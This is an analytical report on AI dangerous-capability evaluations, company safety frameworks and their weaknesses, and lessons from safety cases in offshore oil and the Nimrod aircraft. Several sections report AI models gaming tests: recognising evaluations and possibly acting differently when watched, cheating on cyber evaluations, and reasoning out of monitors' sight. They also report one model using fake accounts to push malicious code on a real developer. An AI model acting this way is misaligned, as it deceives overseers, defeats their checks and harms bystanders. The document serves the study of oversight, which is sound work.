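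Publication can put pressure on a company that ignores private warnings. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review describes how outside researchers told OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. The researchers published their findings 90 days later, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT to make the attack less likely to work only after they published. The review calls this a rare exception because most of the flaws researchers reported had persisted. Still, companies now publish some of their own failures, including the flaws in Microsoft's case studies.

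People whom AI developers did not hire also attack their models. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that handmade attacks circulate widely on online forums. If a company announces that its chatbot resists attack, strangers may disprove the claim the same day, and journalists can repeat the attack. Agile certificates had no comparable source of feedback.

This feedback works best for failures that people enjoy sharing. Someone who tricks a chatbot into swearing will probably post a screenshot, but someone who gets real help with a crime will keep quiet. Developers may therefore hear about pranks within hours and about serious misuse only after the harm is done, if at all.

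## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A company can commission a red team, read its findings and change nothing. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities should be harder to ignore, because the company promises in advance what it will do if a model turns out too capable. But the company usually writes that promise itself and decides whether a result triggers it.

### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

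The company sets a threshold, a level of ability that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Evaluators then test the model and try to bring out everything it can do. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add a stated safeguard or withhold it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a direct test for this kind of ability. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators compare how many succeed in each group.

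In a hypothetical test of 100 novices, 10 of the 50 working without the model succeed, compared with 20 of the 50 working with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 points. An increase of 2 points would hardly be meaningful help, while 38 clearly would, so someone at the company has to decide how to treat the result.

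Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation". It matters because a company about to launch a model would prefer a low score on a weapons test, whereas a ScrumMaster candidate wants a high score on the exam. The company can easily get a low score by giving the model a clumsy prompt, no tools and a single attempt.

### From a research group to company policy and law

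METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

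| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Tests that aim to bring out full ability | 7 |
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, but three name no capability threshold that would trigger them. Only seven policies combine a threshold, thorough testing, safeguards and conditions for halting a release: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. If a policy lacks any one of these elements, a company could follow it and still release a dangerous model.

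Lawmakers then built on the companies' policies. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk for each serious danger, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, so that they always have a threshold left to watch for. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them whether or not they sign. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

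California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and checks whether a model has reached them. The law makes a developer's commitments legally binding but lets the developer choose them. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness, since a company can pass by following its own lax rules.

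SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the watchdog group the Midas Project. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company would earn $1 million in under half an hour. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement to have a safety framework.

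One argument for leaving the details to companies is that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball for this point. A law passed in 2023 might well have required tests that every model now passes. But if companies set the details, nobody outside them has to agree that their thresholds are sensible.

### One model, two scores

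In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but scores on a test of weapons-related abilities could vary just as much. If a policy required extra safeguards at 80%, whether the company needed them would depend on the set-up.

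Both scores are valid. The standard set-up makes models easier to compare, while the adapted one gives a better idea of what a determined user could get out of this model. The higher score is usually the relevant one for a safety threshold, since a criminal would also go beyond the standard set-up.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post of May 2026, documents how often companies change their testing methods. Its author had earlier written OpenAI's explanation of why SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, was no longer a useful measure. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed the tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts, and for the first Mythos model it went back to averaging five. OpenAI used 477 of the tasks.

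If 23 of the 500 tasks are left out, a model that solves 382 of the remaining 477 scores about 80%. On all 500, it could score anywhere from 76.4% to 81%, depending on how many of the missing tasks it solves. Companies often announce new models with leads no bigger than that range.

The post suggests that the cause is time pressure rather than a plot. In the weeks before a launch, a few runs may fail for technical reasons, and nobody wants to delay the release to repeat them. The post proposes that outside organisations run the tests by a standard method, at least a week before release, and publish the results. If a company wants to use its own set-up, the testers would run the tests both ways and report both scores, much as ARC Prize did.

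In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim writes that newer models have often seen old test questions and answers in their training data, and that developers aim for good results on well-known tests. He thinks this makes comparisons very difficult but does not make evaluations meaningless. These problems matter less for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold than for marketing it, because a company has no reason to train its model to do well on a weapons test.

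Tests can also become too easy as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At this pace, it would reach more than 100 hours in about seven months. Evaluators would then need even longer tasks, and paying skilled people to attempt these for comparison is slow and expensive.

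### Companies interpret their own thresholds

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found the wording clear.

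OpenAI also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. So by its own interpretation, a safeguard depended on a condition it could not reliably test. No outside body had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

A similar dispute arose at xAI even though its policy set a numerical threshold. The policy ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own than in a chatbot.

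Google's dispute was over when to run new evaluations. Its policy requires them after a material increase in performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told Gallagher that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also done further safety evaluations. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model, which would mean that users had the new model for a week while Google cited evaluations of the old one.

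With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

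That pressure is a serious problem for any threshold that a company tests itself against, because the more a positive result would hurt the company, the more reason it has to find a negative one. A company that won't have to stop can more easily be honest about what its model can do. Anthropic's weaker promise might therefore produce better measurements, though they would achieve less if the company didn't have to act on them.

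This change comes close to hollowing out Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept its name and thresholds but lost the commitment that gave them much of their force. The case differs from agile because Anthropic announced and explained the change, so nobody had to discover it from failing projects. A casual reader who knows only that the policy exists might still assume that the old commitment stands.

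Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic follows this document without learning whether it keeps its more demanding voluntary promises.

Thresholds keep changing, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising them can be sensible, since the first versions were written when nobody had much experience with such models. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* of "gaslighting" readers in its latest assessment of an autonomy risk. Outsiders can make such complaints publicly but cannot force the company to get a second opinion.

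### Models that recognise tests

Tests of how a model tends to behave assume that it would behave the same way in real use, but that assumption is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

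A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a share *a* of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does, then

observed misbehaviour = (1 − *a*) × misbehaviour in real use

Suppose evaluators see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the real rate is 2%. If it recognises 96% of them, the real rate is 25%. These are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, because a model may wonder whether something is a test without concluding that it is, and may behave no differently even when it reaches that conclusion.

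Anthropic tried to measure more directly how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted the test transcripts in which this awareness seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. A reader can't tell whether the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and so can't correct for that.

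Recognition can also be wrong, and then it can make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its publicly released models. In nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

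In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning includes the belief that everything is simulated.

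Newer models did better in these experiments, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training improved the models or the models recognised the test. Both explanations fit the laboratory results, but they predict very different behaviour outside the laboratory.

Agile had no counterpart to a model that can recognise when it is being tested. The software an agile team tests normally behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Teams may tidy up before an assessor visits, but an assessor can arrive unannounced. It is much harder to test a model without the model detecting it. In one study of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when prompted.

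Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to detect whether it suspects it is being tested, but this method may be becoming less useful. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could, without writing down any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Such a model might also recognise a test without writing that down, although the mathematics result doesn't show that any model does so.

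Every leading model AISI tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models commonly searched for answers online or attacked systems outside the target. Cheating can raise a capability score, and when testing for a danger threshold, a score that is too high is a safer error than one that is too low. But AISI found that cheating depends heavily on how a company trained the model, so two models with equal scores may differ in skill.

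After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Restricting access protects bystanders, but it may make the tests less realistic and easier to recognise as tests.

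### Perplexity as a limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick that needs no test scenarios at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested that companies compare models by how well they predict text. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its average loss over *N* tokens is

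*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

and its perplexity is *e*ᴸ. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects major new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural, but he writes that he does not know what those abilities will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. The main attraction of a limit on general ability is that it would also cover dangers nobody has thought of, which an evaluation cannot do.

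Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the drawbacks and gives his figures.

Perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it later practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

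His second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could, at almost no cost, change its training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Loss was a reliable measure of progress because researchers have always wanted it to be low. If a low loss can halt a project, the company has a reason to want a higher one, so Goodhart's law applies with the incentive reversed.

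Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Even an honest comparison between companies can mislead if their models split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity for that word is 16. If another model splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4, it has predicted the word equally well, but its per-token perplexity is 4. OpenAI staff answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference isn't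 hard. Davidmanheim objects that a good-faith effort to reach a common rule would not leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

In a comment on that post, Zach Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about gaming as Kaplan and preferred limits on computing power. The post's author replied that perplexity is probably harder to manipulate than most alternatives, unless a company sabotages it. But a limit based on perplexity gives companies a reason to sabotage it.

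Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much a cap on perplexity could slow progress if nobody cheated. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of those models (95% interval 35–75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover.

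Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts most of the objections but still finds the measure useful. He notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A limit would have missed that progress. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was glad that OpenAI had published the figures and hoped others would follow.

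Kaplan and Pachocki hold similar positions, since Pachocki always meant to use other measurements as well. Kaplan wants to add overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Models that recognise tests could distort at least the first two, so his additions would bring back some of the problems that perplexity avoids. The two men also work for competing companies, each of which would gain from a measure that restrained the other first. Still, they argued over how a measure could fail before anyone had adopted it, and both published data that helps outsiders judge. Agile's founders did not argue about the ScrumMaster certificate in this way until thousands of people held one.

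### Who has to prove what

Some people who want governments to halt the race to superintelligent AI think evaluations do harm even when the tests are good. They argue that an industry that experts warn could cause human extinction should have to prove its work is safe, whereas evaluations let a company carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

The default rule for releasing models matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose evaluators test ten models and find two dangerous, two safe and six unclear. Companies may release eight models if the rule bars only those shown to be dangerous, but just two if companies must first show that a model is safe.

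These critics add that evaluations accomplish little without a law that forbids dangerous models, and that they draw talent and money away from campaigning for such a law. A minister who hears that a model cannot yet help build a weapon may also worry less about the next model. Evaluators also need companies to give them access, so they have a reason not to offend the companies.

METR said of its early work that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, without enough access for a proper evaluation and with no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR deserves credit for correcting the misunderstanding. The title "Certified ScrumMaster" had made a similar misunderstanding easy.

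Evaluators have since gained better access, but not always more independence. In October 2026, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had seen only the company's internal report, and they expected different terms in future because Anthropic had announced closer access for outside evaluators.

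Defenders of evaluations reply that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public. In most countries a company may sell a new product unless a law forbids it, so somebody has to persuade legislators that AI is different. Test results help to persuade them, and defenders credit evaluators with helping to pass laws such as SB 53. Legislators are also more willing to require a test that already exists. American drug law developed in similar stages. Companies could once sell almost any drug, and Congress did not require them to prove that a drug was both safe and effective until 1962, after a drug disaster.

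The history of drug law is only partly reassuring, because it took a disaster to bring about the strict rule. The critics are also right that the existing laws are weak in one respect. SB 53 bans no capability and lets the company define both the threshold and the response.

Testing alone does not determine who bears the burden of proof. In 2025, companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. A policy can make this the rule by requiring safeguards unless tests rule the danger out. A safety case goes further by requiring the developer to argue that the system is safe, with evaluations as part of the evidence.

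### Releases that evaluations changed

Evaluation results can affect what companies sell, so evaluations are not only for show. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found that it improved on earlier models, significantly so in simulated multi-step attacks. The general public did not get a model of the same class until June, when Claude Fable 5 came out with extra safeguards.

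In September Anthropic released its next model to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1 and put it on general sale, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold for weapons but not CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Because the model was better at hacking, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, knowing that this would block some harmless requests.

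Blocking harmless requests annoys paying customers, so doing it is better evidence than a statement of concern. After the summer's incidents, the company also rated its own risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

Withholding a model can also be good publicity, because a model that Anthropic calls too dangerous for general sale sounds impressive. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview before AISI published its results, so those results confirm the company's judgment but do not show that an outside evaluator could have forced it to withhold the model. Outsiders also cannot see how often a company with a borderline result decided that its model was just below a threshold.

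In these cases Anthropic could still sell the model to some customers, with restrictions. A result that barred it from selling the model at all would cost it far more, and the pressure Karnofsky described would be strongest then.

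## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

British industries had used safety cases for decades before AI companies adopted them. The safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, became a paper exercise, and those who prepared it missed the danger that later killed 14 people.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 men. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, and Occidental had been convicted over some of them. The energy secretary John Wakeham told Parliament that Lord Cullen's public inquiry thought this was not enough because inspectors had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). For example, the company's permit-to-work system, which controls who may work on which equipment, had broken down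 in an earlier fatal accident. Occidental paid a fine, and the system apparently failed again on the night of the disaster.

Cullen proposed that the operator of each platform write a safety case. It would have to show how the company controlled major hazards, where the crew could shelter from a fire, and how they would escape. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case.

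Cullen also wanted regulations mostly to set goals. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) contrasts two old British factory rules. One banned using a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The other required factories to fence dangerous machinery securely, without specifying how. Goals go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, but it is easier to claim to have met them. Under the offshore rules, the operator therefore writes down how it will meet each goal. Once the regulator accepts the case, operating the platform in any other way is an offence.

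Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, thinks the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it. While preparing its case, one operator found that long stretches of pressure-relief pipe had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million on changes. Another calculated how far the effects of a pipe failure would reach, then moved its living quarters to a separate structure at the end of a 70-metre bridge.

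These examples come from a supporter and do not prove that accidents became rarer. But they show a safety case working as intended, because somebody looked for a way the platform could kill people, found one and rebuilt part of the platform. Wilkinson adds that operators prepare a case more rigorously when they know a competent, independent regulator can prohibit the activity. The search for danger and the regulator's power to refuse are therefore the parts of the practice most likely to produce its results.

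### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it had both worked as designed. An inspector who compared XV230 with its drawings might therefore have found nothing wrong. To prevent the accident, somebody had to ask whether the design itself was dangerous, which is what a safety case is for. British military aircraft had needed one since September 2002.

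Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes who produced the safety case. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

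The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot duct was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team signed too, and later rated the fire risk "tolerable". In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

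The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several specific errors.

| Claim in the safety case | Reality |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation reduced the duct's surface temperature | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
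| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the claim about leaks were true, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would have one leak a century. The crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected the second and fourth errors from everyday experience. But they had no part in writing the case, and very few of them knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. The false claim about fire protection was probably worse than leaving the subject out, because it gave anyone worried about a fire a reason not to investigate further.

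The Nimrod safety case had the usual list of hazards, independent adviser and signatures, but it lacked a serious search for danger and a reviewer prepared to refuse approval. This may not have been hollowing out within military aviation, where safety cases had been required for only a few years and the inexperienced Nimrod team may never have had those elements to lose. But the wider practice was hollowed out. Safety cases had led to real changes in the offshore industry, then lost much of their substance as they spread to other fields under the same name.

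Rail safety cases had similar problems before XV230 was lost. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, Cullen heard that rail companies relied on outside consultants to write their safety cases. One witness said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

### What the review changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still called "invaluable" in 2017. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He wanted the cases to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", because he thought the writers should argue that the risks were under control rather than that the aircraft was safe.

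*Nimrod Review*, a statement on the government's response (Haddon-Cave, 2009), reports that the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The ministry also agreed to set up an independent military airworthiness authority. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual uses the old one again. Even after 14 deaths, a damning report and the creation of a new regulator, the authority found that safety cases were still too often just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting it to the claim of safety.

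### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, thinks the trouble starts with asking people to argue for safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) compares her criticisms with Haddon-Cave's. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will naturally mention its 30 years of successful flights, while one asked to find out how it might catch fire will look for places where fuel could reach something hot. The second engineer is much more likely to find the duct, though both may be honest and competent.

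Suppose 10 of 100 systems are dangerous, and skilled authors can write a persuasive case for all 90 safe systems and 8 of the dangerous ones. Requiring a persuasive case then reduces the share of dangerous systems only from 10% to about 8% (8 of 98). If a critical reviewer rejects 7 of those 8, the share falls to about 1% (1 of 91). In this example, most of the protection comes from the reviewer.

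Safety-case advocates have answered Leveson's criticism. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, finds most of her recommendations sensible but says that mature systems such as Britain's have largely adopted them already. That defends safety cases backed by a strong regulator, which the Nimrod's safety case lacked. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* knows companies that present the same arguments about the same equipment in civil aerospace, where the approval process is different, and sees no sign of systematic bias. But he thinks some rules encourage bias, such as a standard that lets companies reuse old software because it is "proven in use" but sets weak requirements for the proof. The Nimrod team made much the same mistake when they treated their aircraft's past use as proof that it was safe.

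Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety assurance, reject some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without this bias. Some advocates now want authors to record every reason their argument might fail, or to write a second case arguing that the system is dangerous. Either practice would build Leveson's preferred kind of search into the safety case, although an author who wants approval may not try very hard to defeat their own argument.

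There is little data to settle the dispute. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell and colleagues, examined a few real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning. The sample is far too small to show how common such errors are or whether they lead to accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not established whether most other safety activities work either. Leveson's alternative may be better, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods on the same systems.

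### Three ways to argue that an AI model is safe

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types. The main three are that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, and that the model can be trusted not to cause one. The fourth, for much more capable systems, relies on the judgment of AI advisers that have proved credible.

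Suppose a company wants a model to run its payroll and worries that it might steal money.

- **It lacks the ability.** The model could not divert a payment unnoticed even if it tried. The evidence would be tests in which it tries and fails.
- **Safeguards would stop it.** The model might manage to change an account number, but a second program checks every change and a person approves large payments. The evidence would be tests in which attackers try to get past these checks.
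- **It can be trusted.** The model could steal the money but would not. The evidence would be how it behaves when it has the chance, and perhaps what researchers can learn from its internal workings.

The first argument is the easiest to test but stops working as models improve. The second can still hold after that, as long as the safeguards keep up with the model. Safety cases may eventually have to rely mainly on the third, which is the hardest to support, partly because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test.

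Britain's AI Security Institute has turned some of these ideas into more detailed templates. In November 2024 its researchers and their collaborators published one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer describes how an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for each attack, specifies the test conditions and connects the results to the claim. A sketch published in January 2025 covers safeguards, using the example of a hypothetical AI agent inside a company and a red team that builds models to steal the company's data. The argument holds only if the red team has brought out the models' full ability and the safeguards work as well in real use as in the test.

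*Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies methods from older safety-critical industries to one of the hardest problems in AI safety, a model that hides its real aims and could help with weapons of mass destruction. It builds on theoretical safety-case "sketches" by AI researchers. Sketches can expose weak points in an argument before anyone depends on it, but they cannot show how a company will behave when a safety case could delay a launch.

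### A worked "lacks the ability" argument

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can write and run code.

*Claim:* the model would not enable someone with little training to break into a typical small company's network.

As evidence, the developer builds 40 simulated company networks. Experts spend a week trying to break into them with the model's help. They have every tool a customer would have, and the model's safeguards are switched off. The model never completes an attack.

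The evidence supports the claim only if several assumptions hold.

| Assumption | How the argument could become empty |
|---|---|
| The simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones | The developer simulates only well-defended companies |
| The experts brought out the model's full ability | They are short of time, or get fewer tools than customers will |
| The model tried its best | It recognises the test and holds back |
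| A model that can't complete an attack gives little help | It does the hardest step, and a person can do the rest |
| The released model is the one they tested | The developer later retrains it or adds tools but keeps the old case |

The document can still show 40 networks and no successful attacks even if one of these assumptions fails. A reviewer therefore needs to examine the networks, the testers' instructions and the version of the model as well as the final score. The Nimrod safety case had similar gaps between its description of the aircraft and the actual aircraft.

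The fourth assumption is easy to overlook. A model that can do only the second of an attack's three steps would score zero on a test of complete attacks. But if that is the step that used to require an expert, the model has removed the main obstacle for an amateur.

Arguments of this kind also go out of date quickly. If an attack took a skilled person 200 hours, public models would reach tasks of that length in less than 11 months at the pace METR reported in November 2026. A developer could reuse most of the text of last year's safety case even though its conclusion might no longer be true.

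### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Reviewing staff use is sensible because a model can also do damage inside a company. In July, OpenAI restored limited access to an internal model that could work for long periods without supervision, after pausing its use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring staff use revealed behaviour that the earlier tests had missed, so a safety case based on those tests alone would not have covered it.

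A month later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI has a second set of rules for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two sets may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers of OpenAI's safety cases therefore need to know which definition each one uses.

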